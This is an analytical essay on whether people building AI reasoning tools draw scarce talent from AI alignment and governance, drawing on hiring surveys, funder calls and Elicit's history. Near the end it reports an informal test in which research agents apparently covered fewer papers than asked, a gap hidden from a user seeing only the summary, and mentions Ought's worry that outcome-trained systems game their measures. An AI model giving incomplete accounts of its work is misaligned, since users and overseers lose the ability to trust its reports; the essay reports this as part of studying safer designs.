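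The essay predicts that the applications will often do more good than direct technical work on safety, because they could direct far more AI labour and few people have explored them. It also argues that political work is more prone to crowding, since people in politics compete for a few important opportunities for influence, while people who build tools can work in parallel. A footnote in Forethought's forum version adds that governments may be unable to keep up if AI advances quickly. Builders can also start without anyone's agreement, while slowing down a dangerous technology often requires a consensus.

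Forethought concludes from this that perhaps 30% of people in the existential risk field should focus on AI applications now, and that it could easily make sense for more than half to do so once the applications become very important.

For builders, the argument about crowding matters most, because it implies that the hundredth builder would be nearly as useful as the tenth. The argument is more convincing for writing software than for getting people to use it. A hundred forecasting systems would compete for the attention of the same few ministers, each of whom might learn to use one. Vaintrob returned to adoption several times in the interview. When asked what people might later wish they had started sooner, she named slow work such as building interest in a tool and changing how institutions operate. Getting governments to use these tools therefore requires some of the same methods as policy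 work. A fact-checking tool for the public is less affected by this problem, although it still has to win readers' trust.

Political work may also be less crowded than the argument assumes. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum essay from 2026, argues that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research, because policymakers still worry about the wrong risks. It reports that industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did. If most of the people competing for officials' attention are lobbyists for AI companies, one more advocate who fears a catastrophe may do more good than Forethought suggests. The essay doesn't compare advocacy with work on reasoning tools, though.

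Freedom to act alone also has a drawback. Vaintrob mentioned the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when any one of many people can go ahead with a risky project, the person who most underestimates the harm is likely to do it. She thought this was a reason to be extra careful about speeding up anything dangerous.

### Who would count towards the 30%

Vaintrob said that 30% was "just a loose number" meant to give a sense of scale. Her interviewer guessed that reaching it would require at least a hundred times as many people as were then in the field. She replied that it depended on definitions but would take at least a fivefold increase. A fivefold increase to 30% means that 6% were already doing this work, and a hundredfold increase means 0.3%. The estimates differ so much because almost anything that uses AI against an existential risk could count.

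For example, an alignment researcher who spends the year automating alignment research would count. Forethought also encourages people to stay in their current fields and prepare their work for automation by documenting good examples and breaking projects into self-contained tasks. The field could get a long way towards 30% without anyone leaving alignment or any new fact-checkers.

The figure is also a share of people already in the field, whatever their skills. A reader of Forethought's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the right share was closer to 5%. The reader argued that people who understood AI safety had no comparative advantage in interface design, because they could pay human or AI contractors to do it, and that they should instead do what outsiders could not, such as judging the output of an automated safety researcher. One of the authors replied that it would be surprising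 if nobody in the community had a comparative advantage in interface design, and that the work could still be a priority even if the best way to do it was to spend a lot of money. The reader then admitted to knowing almost nothing about interface design.

If the reader is right, funders could hire contractors from outside the field without taking anyone away from alignment. But then a web developer who worries about AI would have no special reason to do the work personally. They would have one if deciding what to build required a good understanding of the risks, as it probably does for a tool for advising governments on AI. It is much less clear that coding the tool requires it.

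The reader also expected companies to build most of the reasoning tools, because politicians and business leaders would pay for better predictions. The reader therefore preferred to automate safety research. The author pointed out that whoever leads the race to build advanced AI will obviously want automated safety research too.

### Would companies build the tools anyway?

In its September 2025 profile, 80,000 Hours prominently discusses the objection that someone who wants to do good could leave AI reasoning tools to companies and work on something else. AI companies are racing to make models that reason well, and other firms can make money by applying them to particular tasks. The profile accepts that commercial incentives generally reduce what one extra person adds.

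Its first reply is that a lead of a few months is valuable. If a company later overtakes the project, the early work may still have attracted investors or produced knowledge that helps the next tool arrive sooner. If everyone waits for general models to become good at forecasting and negotiation, the tools may arrive only after AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Builders can also choose products that companies neglect.

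80,000 Hours cites the COVID-19 vaccines to show that useful products can lag behind the science. Researchers had proved the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. The example is weaker than it looks, because nobody could design a vaccine against that virus before it appeared. Vaintrob saw a sign that there were more opportunities than people to pursue them in the fact that AI made up 80 or 90% of the latest group of companies at Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and incubators were still asking for more. Having so many AI start-ups also means that a builder has more competitors.

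Suppose a forecasting tool would be useful for 24 months, until the most important decisions have been made, and a company would release an equally good one six months after the builder's. If the value is spread evenly over the 24 months, the builder adds 6/24 of it, so c is 0.25. If instead only one decision matters, c is close to 1 if that decision falls in the first six months and close to 0 if it falls later. The timing argument therefore makes c very uncertain but does not show that it is high.

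Neglected products avoid this problem, because c stays close to 1 when nobody else would build the tool. But T may be small if companies stayed away because few people want the product. Vaintrob pointed to a more promising kind of gap, where important users, such as government officials, don't have much money or don't spend it on technology. A builder who knows what these officials need could have both a high c and a high T.

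### A few hundred people

After weighing these objections, 80,000 Hours would like a few hundred particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people to work on the tools. It rates the work only "sometimes recommended", partly because the routes to impact are less tested than in more mature fields. It expects some projects to achieve very little and a few to do harm.

Whether a few hundred people is fewer than 30% of the field depends on the field's size, which Forethought doesn't give. If 1,000 people worked on existential risk, 30% would be 300, but if 5,000 did, it would be 1,500. The two organisations are also counting different things and make different assumptions about how ready the field is.

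| Assumption | Forethought | 80,000 Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work that counts | Reasoning and coordination tools, tools against single dangers, and automation of one's own safety work | Reasoning and coordination tools, and the work that supports them |
| People who should do it | Many of those already working on existential risk | Entrepreneurial people with strong judgement about projects |
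| Readiness of the field | Many people can contribute now, in parallel | Few jobs exist, and more people can follow if the first few hundred succeed |
| Value compared with other work | Often higher than direct technical work, and easier to contribute to than politics | Possibly lower than work on a top-priority problem |

80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is less optimistic than Forethought, and their different definitions only partly explain the gap. Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. 80,000 Hours wants a small group to find out what works before many others commit themselves. Forethought thinks AI is advancing too quickly to wait, and that people who enter a field early have an advantage. A builder who expects dangerous systems within two years can't wait for others to find out what works, but would also have little time to recover from choosing the wrong product.

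The two organisations may also differ over how much damage a careless newcomer could do. *AI for epistemics*, a forum essay, argues that AI could make it either easier or harder for people to understand the world. It also argues that the initial direction could have large effects because the changes reinforce themselves. If so, the quality of the early projects matters more than their number. This favours a few hundred careful people over rapid expansion, though it is also a reason for them to start soon.

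The 80,000 Hours profile cautiously advises anyone interested to first get to know people in AI safety who can help them think through specific projects. Those who aren't ready can learn to start projects at any harmless company, preferably in technology, or join a government agency and later help it adopt the tools. The profile adds that teams need product managers and operations staff as well as engineers. It also advises people to be ready to change jobs if other needs become more pressing, which is easier for a web developer than for a founder with employees and investors.

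### Opinion in 2026

80,000 Hours evidently edited its profile in 2026, because the page now links to Cotton-Barratt et al. (2026), part of the series *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, published that February. The estimate is still a few hundred. 80,000 Hours lists AI-enhanced decision making among its "emerging priorities" and power-seeking AI systems among its "core problems". Forethought wrote in 2026 about how the obstacles to better tools were changing, but didn't give a new figure for the share of the field.

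In February, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk to choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14. When asked about resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, respondents gave an average answer of −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and the others towards less.

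These answers support the critics on governance much more than on alignment. A builder who accepts them has more reason to consider what they could do in policy or advocacy than to worry about leaving an alignment job unfilled. Memos that attendees wrote for the summit broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than funding. One respondent thought it much more important to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations than to recruit more juniors. 80,000 Hours wants the same kind of experienced people to work on reasoning tools.

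Commenters on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* criticised the choice of respondents. One estimated that the attendees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject, and complained that the organisers had recommended memos that favoured some answers. The survey's organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. The same commenter noted that the question about resources was ambiguous, because some respondents may have wanted every area to grow, while others imagined dividing a fixed total and had to give something a negative score.

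Attendees at the summit also disagreed about automated alignment research. Some regarded it as a workable strategy, and others wondered whether it was more than a hope. This matters for the 30%, because anyone who shares the doubt has reason to discount a large part of the work that Forethought wants people to take up.

### An attempt to recruit the 30%

Shortly before an effective altruism conference in London in 2025, Alejandro Acelas reread Forethought's essay to prepare for a meeting with Vaintrob, and the 30% figure caught his attention. He dropped several contract jobs and set out to get 30% of the existential risk community working on such applications, or to find out why that wasn't worth doing. He thought success might move hundreds of people to more valuable work, while failure would take up six months of his time, which he would at least have spent in good company.

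Two months later he described his progress in *Expanding EA's AI builder community*. He had met people who were building things with AI, asked organisations how they could use it better, and started a manifesto that he struggled to finish. When he asked the builders he admired how to find more people like them, he rarely got a concrete answer. He also found it hard to name specific ways an individual could use AI to become visibly more productive.

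He also had trouble finding products to recruit people for. He saw few AI applications, "if any", that he could support wholeheartedly. The projects he kept for himself included software for background checks on people who order DNA, which guards against a single danger and is not a reasoning tool.

Acelas concluded that the field badly needed builders who could work out what was worth making, show prototypes to users and keep improving them. His experience fits that conclusion, but it also fits the view that the field can't yet absorb many people. Either way, it counts against sending large numbers of web developers into the field now, because someone has to find good projects for them first. It counts less against sending founders, who should be good at finding such projects themselves.

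Two months is too short for a fair trial, and he was still enthusiastic. Three days after the post appeared, Acelas asked the forum how recruitment for AI safety had come to work so well. In August he shared a list of 16 proposals for AI projects in science and security. Other organisers have also been unsure how to bring people in. Notes kept by Manifold, a prediction market company, from conversations around the AI for Epistemics hackathon include doubts about whether such events lead to finished projects. According to a 2026 reply on Forethought's newsletter, further fellowships were under consideration but uncertain.

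### How independent the advice is

Most of this advice comes from people with a stake in the field. Ought wrote its post to attract staff and readers to its work. Acelas wanted others to join him. The Future of Life Foundation, which paid for the 2025 builders' fellowship, also supported Cotton-Barratt's work on Forethought's essay. People who know a field well usually work in it, so having a stake doesn't make their advice wrong. But people who tried building a reasoning tool and then left the field are less likely to publish an essay about it than those who stayed.

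The advisers also learned from one another. Stuhlmüller, of Elicit, commented on drafts of Forethought's essay. 80,000 Hours drew extensively on that essay for its profile and thanked Vaintrob in the acknowledgements. Acelas took his target from the same essay and thanked both of its authors. Their shared recommendation of the tools is therefore closer to one opinion than to four. Their disagreement may be more informative, because 80,000 Hours knew Forethought's case well, had help from one of the people who made it, and still recommended the work less widely than Forethought did.

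None of these numbers is based on measured output. Forethought did not calculate its 30% from the results of earlier projects, and 80,000 Hours presents its figure of a few hundred as a guess. Better estimates would require someone to record which decisions a tool changed, how long a comparable commercial product took to appear, and how much the second hundred builders added to the work of the first. Employers in alignment and governance have an easier task, because they can count the applicants for a post and compare their work.

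## Hiring evidence: are builders scarce in alignment and governance?

Alignment and governance organisations complain that they can't find the people they need, yet some receive hundreds of applications for a single post, because the applicants are often not the people they lack. Whether reasoning tools divert scarce people from alignment and governance therefore depends on which posts builders could realistically get.

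### What employers say they lack

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of whom worked on technical safety. They described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation may have the money for ten more juniors but enough supervisors for only two. Employers respond by hiring people who need almost no supervision. They give more weight to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate than to interviews or even publications.

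MATS divides research staff into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly within an established line of research, "Connectors" start new lines of research, and "Amplifiers" manage people and projects so that others get more done. In 2025 employers still wanted Iterators most, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing.

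MATS had used the same types in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a May 2024 report based on 31 interviews. At that time, organisations with fewer than ten staff mainly wanted Iterators, while those with 10 to 30 prioritised managers. When a reader of the later report asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up, MATS had not checked formally, but its interviewer thought they had been roughly right about the direction of change.

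80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 career guide, cites two surveys of AI safety employers, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. In both, employers struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and senior programme manager. In a May interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd also mentioned a shortage of operations staff, and added communications and policy. Neither list includes web developers or designers.

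Governance employers, by contrast, told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. These employers want people who know the policy questions and have worked in government, and much of that knowledge comes only from doing the work. This qualifies 80,000 Hours' view that governance badly needs people with technical training. Such training may be rare in governance, but it isn't enough for these employers on its own. This finding is less certain than the one about technical work because MATS held fewer interviews about governance.

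These employers all reported what they want, not what one more person would add. A post may be hard to fill because it pays badly or the advertisement is confusing. An employer also sees only what a recruit would do for that organisation, not what the recruit would have done elsewhere. In the test for a single builder, an employer's complaint suggests that R, the replacement's contribution, is low, but it is little help in estimating A, what the builder would achieve in the post.

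The sources also overlap. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, helped guide the 2025 interviews and wrote *AI safety undervalues founders*. He also supplied much of the material for 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which lists research managers, executives and founders as missing. 80,000 Hours adds that other leaders in the field have told it similar things, but part of the agreement between these sources is Kidd's own opinion.

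### How strong are the other applicants?

Kidd reported in the discussion of his essay that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort (MATS 2026). A cohort has about 120 fellows (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*), so there was roughly one place for every 18 applicants. Pivotal, which runs a similar research fellowship, accepts around 3% of applicants and says comparable programmes accept 1% to 5%. Research grants are competitive too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in the first funding round of its Alignment Project and funded 60.

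These rates exaggerate how many people the field turns away, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten fellowships, each with 30 places, and nobody gets more than one offer. Every fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but 30% of the applicants get a place somewhere.

Acceptance rates also don't measure how good the next candidate would have been. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and a rough guess in the comments on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* was that the bar for the last fellow admitted had stayed about the same. If so, many candidates just below the cutoff are as good as those just above it, and a junior candidate who withdraws is easy to replace.

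Kidd and one of his critics argued over the same question at MATS. The critic thought that the median participant had become worse over the last few cohorts, and claimed that half the participants could barely say why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd called that claim incorrect and replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all improved. He and the critic were partly measuring different things, since a cohort can become better at engineering while thinking less about strategy. Kidd's figures are discouraging for a web developer, because they suggest that competition has grown in the skill that the developer would bring.

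Ordinary vacancies also attract many applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 25 interviews from 2026, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and recruiters. One employer received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and another routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready to advance immediately. But the number of applications doesn't show how many candidates are strong. Recruiters also met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs, and one organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in trial work.

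Even the shortage of supervisors is hard to measure. MATS, the field's best-known programme, accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Many people who offer to supervise are therefore turned away, though MATS may be right that most of them would be poor mentors. Another of Kidd's critics thought MATS had chosen badly and dropped almost all the mentors who worked on the problems that matter.

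### Vacancies and the money behind them

Organisations advertise more posts when their grants grow, even if the supply of candidates stays the same. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The funder also expects other philanthropists to bring new money. 80,000 Hours knows of one AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. Its roughly 40 vacancies will reflect a bigger budget, and they will show a shortage of talent only if they stay open for a long time.

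Vacancies can also understate the need for staff, because organisations don't advertise roles they aren't allowed to fill. MATS found that some large organisations had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't because of internal limits on headcount.

Another sign of demand comes from 80,000 Hours, which runs a headhunting service for organisations that want advanced AI to go well. An AI system draws up a list from a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a human headhunter refines it. De Santis (2026) reports that the service ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026. Hiring managers contacted about three times as many of the suggested candidates as in a typical quarter.

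That is strong evidence that employers are looking hard, but weaker evidence that posts stay empty. About half of the people who eventually got the jobs had never been in the database, so employers often found someone by another route. The service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025, which is few compared with 187 searches in three months. De Santis gives only totals, so the searches could be mostly for managers or mostly for engineers.

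Some posts stay empty because employers would rather wait than risk a bad hire. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one senior professional said that applying to manage a small team took eight months and eight stages, including eight hours of work tests. Most of the professionals interviewed had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences, and many were still looking, although Todd had told Qureshi that people can move into operations, communications or policy jobs in a couple of months. The interviewees may have had worse luck than other applicants, since most of them came forward after an earlier article about how hard it is to get in.

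An unfilled job in alignment or governance is a reason not to work on reasoning tools only if the builder could get that job. Many builders can't know whether they could until they apply, which is a reason to follow Ben West's advice and let employers compare candidates. Employers could also learn more from each other. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, said that organisations often run separate full hiring rounds for very similar skills. One employer's runner-up may be the person another employer can't find. In that case, the person who would take the job if the builder didn't is better than the second employer thinks.

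No reliable count of the technical or governance workforce exists for 2026, so nobody can say what share of posts is vacant. The evidence is still good enough to compare kinds of builder, and it suggests that some are scarcer than others.

| Profile | Likely alternative | What happens if the builder doesn't take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junior developer | A fellowship, or a junior engineering post on a research team | Another applicant of similar ability takes it |
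| Senior engineer | Safety engineering at an AI company, or a senior technical or security post elsewhere | The AI company usually moves one of its own engineers; a smaller employer may have to wait |
| Product manager or designer | Few posts under either title, but research and programme management are open to good managers | A management post may stay empty; a designer often has no post to leave |
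| Experienced founder | A new organisation, or an executive post in a growing one | Often nobody starts the organisation; the executive post may stay empty or go to someone junior |

### Junior developers

A junior developer who joins an AI safety fellowship takes a place that someone almost as good would have filled, and then needs supervision, which the field is short of. A − R, the gain from having this person instead of the next applicant, is close to zero. That leaves D on the alignment side, which is whatever the displaced applicant would go on to do.

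D is hard to estimate because researchers track accepted applicants but not rejected ones. MATS reports that, depending on the cohort, between half and four-fifths or more of the alumni who answered its survey worked at an AI safety organisation, though alumni still engaged with the field were more likely to answer. D could be substantial if rejected applicants join other fellowships, but would be small if they take ordinary software jobs.

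Future supervisors can come only from today's juniors, but if the fellowships are full, a junior who stays away does not reduce the number in training. A shortage of senior people in 2026 is therefore a good reason to start training now only for someone exceptional, and few people can tell beforehand that they are. Employers also told MATS that they expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

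The charge of misallocation is therefore weak for this group, but that doesn't make the tools a good choice for them. Small tool projects also have little time to train people, and a beginner may add as little there as on an alignment team. A beginner who builds a fact-checker doesn't have much reason to expect that it will matter.

### Senior engineers

AI companies separate safety research from the work of putting its results into their products. A research team might find a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Engineers then have to build that method into the production model without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS found that this engineering takes senior software skills, which people usually acquire over years in industry, and that people can learn the specific work only at such a company.

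The companies fill most of these posts with their own staff, who already know the systems, so even an experienced engineer has a hard time getting in from outside. If one does, the internal candidate probably stays on another team and perhaps makes the company's models more capable, which someone who fears a catastrophe may regard as harmful. In that case D is negative, and the loss from leaving the safety post to the insider is smaller still.

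Outside the companies, the senior people in short supply are mainly researchers. MATS calls the skill they need "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and drop bad ones without constant guidance. An engineer who has spent fifteen years building payment systems will have learned some of this, such as how to limit a project's scope, but not which experiments on a model would be informative. Engineers who have led teams may be better suited to managing researchers than to doing research themselves.

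Security is the main exception. Nearly half of the AI companies' posts on 80,000 Hours' job board have called for information-security skills, and much of that expertise carries over from ordinary industry. An engineer who has protected a bank's servers could help stop a hostile state from stealing a model. The objection that reasoning tools divert talent from alignment and policy has some force for such an engineer, and much less for one who has spent the same years on shopping sites. It may also be stronger for senior engineers in general, because MATS's interviewees found that senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than juniors do.

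### Product managers and designers

Alignment and governance organisations rarely advertise for product managers. Some of the professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* said the field had not yet recognised product management as a separate function. One had about 15 years of senior experience with digital products, and organisations couldn't name a way to use it. Another had a decade of such experience and was told to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what kind of project would count.

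Many designers probably lose nothing by working on reasoning tools rather than alignment or governance. But employers who have never had a product manager can't easily judge what one would add. A governance organisation might write excellent reports that no official reads, and never think of hiring someone who studies how officials find and use information.

Some product work is also advertised under other names. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours advertised for a "Headhunting Product Specialist" in London at £93,000 to £109,000. The recruit would run some searches but spend most of their time improving the service by testing AI models, interviewing hiring managers and finding out which searches succeed. The job resembles product management, but someone looking for design or product jobs in AI safety might miss it.

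The larger opportunity is in management. MATS employs research managers in Berkeley and London who guide and coordinate its fellows while mentors direct the science. According to 80,000 Hours, the job requires some familiarity with the research but not the ability to do it well, and former project managers, people managers and executive coaches can excel at it. Such posts are hard to fill, partly because people who care about AI safety would rather do research themselves. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer people want the job. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* explains vacancies in training programmes and similar support work the same way.

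A product manager who has kept engineers, designers and customers working towards one goal has much of what these posts require. If no other suitable candidate applies, R is close to zero and the critics have a point. A designer who has never managed anyone would compete with the hundreds of other applicants for general posts, so the critics' charge is about as weak for that designer as for a junior developer.

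### Experienced founders

Coefficient Giving launched a public search for founders in September 2026. Its *Project Tailwind* describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and calls talent the bottleneck. It says people have only begun to build AI's equivalents of the authorities that certify aircraft, the investigators who study crashes, and the regulators that oversee drug trials. Coefficient Giving wants "philanthropic founders", who will create things that markets won't pay for, and it offers a bounty for successful referrals.

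Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million for launching an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million for expanding one. Most builders of reasoning tools have been offered much smaller grants. The experience Coefficient Giving looks for includes building complex software and founding or scaling companies, which advocates of reasoning tools also want in a founder.

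The projects without owners include plenty of software. The leader of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team listed several in Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*:

- router software that would help a company detect and block attempts to steal its models
- tools that monitor AI systems in use for dangerous behaviour
- a better system for reporting and tracking incidents
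- technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty

Most such work has no significant project behind it because, according to the team leader, funders receive no promising applications.

This undermines the usual form of the argument from fit, which contrasts building products with research and policy work. A founder who builds a monitoring tool is also building a product. Being better at products than at research is a reason to build something, but it isn't a reason to choose a forecasting system over software that protects models from theft.

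If nobody else would start the monitoring project, R and D are both close to zero, and alignment loses all of A when the founder chooses a reasoning tool. The reasoning tool may have no other founder either, in which case c is close to 1. The founder then has to compare T, the value of the reasoning tool, with A, the value of the monitoring tool, and building skill counts equally for both. The charge of misallocation is strongest here, but it is correct only if the monitoring tool would do more good.

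Founders may not be quite so scarce. Project Tailwind is Coefficient Giving's first call of this kind, and the funder didn't know how much interest to expect. Its staff had recently underestimated the response to another call, for organisations that help people move into high-impact careers. That call drew so many good applications that Coefficient Giving gave about $13 million to 28 organisations, far more than it had planned. AI safety founders may likewise have been waiting for somebody to offer money publicly. If many now apply, a founder who chooses reasoning tools will be easier to replace in AI safety.

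Kidd's evidence for the shortage is indirect. He reports that applications to MATS from would-be mentors were growing by half each year, and those from would-be researchers even faster, while the number of researchers in the field grew by only a quarter. He infers that the field needs more organisations and training programmes to absorb the applicants, and so more founders. He calls his own essay "a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like". A critic replied that anyone who simply wants the field to grow could join a large organisation such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb plenty of talent.

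The same critic's more serious worry was that an AI safety organisation can keep going for years without reducing any risk, whereas a start-up that sells a bad product to ordinary customers runs out of money. Founders who don't understand the problem may drift towards whatever sells, such as training environments that help AI companies make their models more capable. Kidd answered that he knew of only two start-ups with roots in AI safety that sold such things, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. But most of those 150 could be harmless and still achieve little, so a founder new to the subject shouldn't assume that A is large.

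Employers act on a similar worry when they fill executive posts. 80,000 Hours describes a strong candidate as someone who has led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100. Yet employers often reject people with impressive careers early on because they haven't shown that they understand AI safety or the employer's priorities. Many organisations promote their own junior staff instead. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. For a founder without that knowledge, the executive post isn't yet a real alternative. R is also higher than the vacancy suggests, because a promoted junior will do part of the job.

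Alignment and governance would lose most if founders who understand AI risk and have already built an organisation worked elsewhere. Coefficient Giving suggests that such founders use their early funding to talk to people already working on the problem, and it will consider paying for a new team inside an existing organisation if that makes more sense than starting a new one.

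## Project records: what builders of reasoning tools have achieved

Experienced founders are the people whose loss would hurt alignment and governance most, so it matters what founders who chose reasoning tools instead have achieved. Two of the best-documented cases are Elicit, which grew out of an alignment lab, and the AI programs that now write many of the Community Notes on X. Both reach many people and have done well in some tests. Their makers have not yet pointed to a major decision about AI that the tools changed.

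### Four levels of achievement

The same scale can be applied to every project, from a working product up to a changed decision.

| Achievement | What would show it | What falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A working product | People outside the team can use it for its purpose | A demonstration that only its makers can run |
| Regular users | Many people return to it month after month | Sign-ups and free trials |
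| Better judgement in a test | People with the tool reach sounder conclusions than similar people without it | A high score for the software alone |
| A consequential decision changed | An important choice went differently because of the tool | A customer who consulted the tool before deciding |

A project doesn't have to pass through these levels in order. A forecasting system with ten users could change a decision if one of them advises a head of government, while a popular research assistant might only save students time. A high score for the software still matters because advice has to be good to help, but officials can ignore a good forecast or trust a bad one.

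### From Ought to Elicit

Andreas Stuhlmüller co-founded Ought as a nonprofit. According to his Foresight Institute profile, Ought explored two approaches to aligning AI systems as they grow more capable: splitting hard questions into smaller ones ("factored cognition") and supervising the steps of the reasoning ("process supervision").

Ought argued in 2022 that checking only the answers doesn't work for questions about the distant future, because nobody can wait to see what happens. It also feared that systems trained only on results would learn to game the measure of success. It therefore wanted its product, Elicit, to greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world and to be a working example from which researchers could learn about safe designs for very capable AI.

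By 2021 Ought had identified some basic research tasks, such as search, summary and classification. It used a language model for each task and linked the tasks into a tool for reviewing scientific literature, which about 1,500 people used every month. One reader asked whether Ought should worry less about commercial success and concentrate on designing safe systems. Ought replied that, as a nonprofit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product and would pursue one only as far as this served its mission. It also admitted that it was not yet supporting safety researchers very well.

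That reply soon went out of date. In September 2023 Elicit raised $9 million and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In February 2025 it raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation and reported that more than 400,000 researchers used the product each month, over 250 times the 2021 figure. Elicit clearly has a working product and regular users, which many software companies never achieve.

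Most of its users are not the people advocates of reasoning tools hope to reach. Jungwon Byun said in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview with the founders on The Cognitive Revolution, that academics and other individuals were the largest group. The company also worked with seven of the top 20 life-science companies.

Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an investor update, explains why the company came to concentrate on drugs when it wants to improve high-stakes decisions. Elicit can't start with problems that have little revenue potential, and organisations like to buy things with a measurable payoff. This makes a tool harder to sell when it is meant for decisions whose quality is hard to measure. After experimenting with several fields, Elicit found the best fit in health economics, where drug companies estimate how cost-effective a medicine is. Analysts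 there combine clinical trials, economic models and health records, much as a policy analyst combines different kinds of evidence.

Elicit concedes that health economics isn't the most central field for managing the arrival of advanced AI. It also says much of the work is persuasion, since a drug company wants to convince authorities that its product is worthwhile. Elicit suggests helping regulators too, so that both sides have to reason better.

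Elicit plans to prove itself in health economics and then move into government, policy and AI companies earlier than a normal business would. In its update, it guesses that AI will match human researchers at the leading AI companies in about 2030, which leaves four years. Elicit expects to automate most of its own operations in that time, but says AI can do little to speed up building customer relationships. If AI reaches that level two years sooner, the company may still be selling to drug companies when governments make the decisions it was founded to improve.

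### What remains of the alignment aim

In 2023 Elicit hoped its example would spread process supervision. Users would learn that they could demand transparent AI, software companies would learn to supply it, and the makers of the underlying models would support them. By June 2026 Stuhlmüller believed that those makers put a lot of effort into grading final answers and little into evaluating how the models reach them, though he called this speculation. Elicit runs on their models, so it has whatever tendencies that training produces.

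Elicit supervises the order of the work. Its research agent writes a short program in a language the company designed. The program sends each paper to other models, which first check whether it is relevant and then extract the data. Every paper therefore gets the same treatment, even when there are thousands.

Stuhlmüller described an informal test in which his team told several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, and then asked how many they had analysed. The reply he recounted was an apology for not covering all 100. A user who saw only the finished summary would not have known. Elicit's method prevents this kind of failure, but the reasoning within each step is as hard to inspect as in any other product built on the same models.

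In about 2021 Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer, a program that displays the steps a model takes. Building it taught Ought about the limits of its original idea. Byun said the team found that reading those steps in order was an inefficient way to check the work and would not scale. She now favours independent checks, such as changing an assumption to see whether the conclusion still holds. This lesson is useful to alignment researchers who want people to oversee long chains of AI reasoning.

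There is little sign that the wider industry followed Elicit's example. Stuhlmüller thought Anthropic had recently launched a feature with similar properties, but several companies have the same problem and could arrive at the same design independently. By 2026, a builder who had joined Ought for its alignment research would be working mainly on a commercial research assistant. The assistant has some alignment content, but much less than the 2022 plan implied.

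### Does Elicit improve judgement?

Most tests of Elicit measure how accurately it finds and copies information. The company compared its software with 994 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorously assessing medical evidence. It reported that the software's search found 95% of the studies it should have found and that its data extraction was 96% accurate.

Independent researchers were less impressed by earlier versions of Elicit. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues compared the data that Elicit and a human reviewer extracted from randomised trials. Elicit's data was equal to the reviewer's in 20.7% of cases and contained more in 29.3%, though the extra data wasn't always useful. In the other half, it deviated or matched only partly, which isn't always a mistake. They warned that a person may need to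 check everything Elicit extracts.

Some review teams already use AI tools to extract data from articles. *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a review of services for people who inject drugs, used Elicit for this, and one of three people then checked each entry. Elicit saved the team time on the first pass, but the reviewers still made the judgements.

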